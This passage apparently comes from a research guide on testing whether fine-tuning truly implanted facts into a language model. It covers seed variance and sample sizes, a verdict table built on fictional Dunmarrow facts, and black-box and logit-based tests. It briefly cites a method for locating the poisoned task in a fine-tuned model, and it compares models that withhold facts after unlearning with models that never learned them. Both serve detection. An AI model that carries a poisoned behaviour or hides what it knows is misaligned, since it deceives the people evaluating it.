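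*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that scores on one task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across seeds (a variance of 18.22), and that no seed was better across tasks.

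To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each kind of run needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With $\sigma = 4.4$, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds. The two-point difference on consequences would need about 100, while the difference of 89 points on new wording is clear with three. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is itself very rough, so these numbers are only a guide.

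The team should report each seed separately. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three scores average 73.8%, but two runs went well and one went badly, so the average doesn't represent any of them.

### From results to a verdict

| Pattern of results | Explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The style has changed, but new wording is no better than in the format and shuffled models | Format learning | Practise on half of the facts and test the rest, in case the model stored them without stating them |
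| The model predicts Dunmarrow's floods and Ostrell's equally often, and a constant vector restores this in the base model | Redirection | Repeat the training with ordinary text mixed in |
| New wording is high, consequences and two-step questions stay low, and practice does not help | Isolated association | Train on more varied documents if the model has to use the facts |
| New wording, two-step questions and consequences are high, and Ostrell stays low | Integrated concept | Change one fact and see whether the related answers change too |
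| New wording is high, and the model predicts floods for both cities | Mixed: isolated association and redirection | Test consequences that have nothing to do with flooding |
| Some facts pass every test and others pass only new wording | Mixed: integrated concept and isolated associations | Give a verdict for each fact instead of an average |
| The model knows a fact in one form of question but not in another | Undecided between weak storage and a failure to retrieve | Train on the missing form with unrelated facts before teaching the Dunmarrow facts |
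| A constant vector trained from scratch restores a few dozen facts | Undecided between redirection and storage in the vector | Teach several hundred facts and repeat the test |
| The base model fails even with the facts in the prompt | Undecidable with these questions | Write easier questions |
| The base model passes without the facts | Undecidable with these facts | Choose facts it can't guess |
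| The seeds lead to different verdicts | Undecided | Train more seeds, and report how often each verdict occurs |

### When only the outputs are visible

Someone who can only send prompts to the model can still run the tests that decided the Dunmarrow case, because those tests compare answers. They can reword the questions, ask about consequences and about Ostrell, and ask the base model the same questions if it is available. Such tests work best when the tester knows what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, agents that could only question the models usually failed to identify the training topic.

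A customer can also do the format and shuffled runs through a commercial fine-tuning service, but may not be able to choose which weights to train. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested whether such services could teach GPT and Gemini models new knowledge, and notes that the providers' documentation does not explain the training method. If a model fails to learn the facts through a service, the service's settings may therefore be the cause.

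Access to token probabilities allows stronger tests. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) generates text while exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned and base models at every step. A general form of this method gives token $t$ the score

$$z_{\text{ft}}(t) + \alpha\,\big[z_{\text{ft}}(t) - z_{\text{base}}(t)\big]$$

where $z$ is a model's score before softmax and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to exaggerate. This recovered implanted facts word for word, including numbers and names. If it produced the right opening year for each of Dunmarrow's pumping stations, that would be good evidence of storage, but not of an integrated concept.

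Many services return probabilities for only a few tokens, but these may be enough for simpler comparisons. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding the poisoned task in a fine-tuned model. The method's first stage needed only the five most likely tokens at each position.

The probability of the right answer can also help distinguish a fact that a model withholds from one it never learned. In GPT-2 Small, the average natural logarithm of this probability was −9.0 for Kaleem's never-taught model, but −46 and −28 for the two models that had learned to withhold the facts. If a model was never trained on facts about a person, nothing in its training would lower the probability of the right answer in particular. Part of the drop after unlearning was general damage, because one method also lowered the value by 10 to 17 for people who were in no model's training data. The test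 therefore needs untaught facts for comparison, and it may not work for a model that withholds answers for another reason, such as training to refuse.

If the service returns only text, asking the same question many times gives a rough estimate of the probability of each common answer. These answers can't show that the facts are in the model's weights, since the service may supply them in a hidden part of the prompt.
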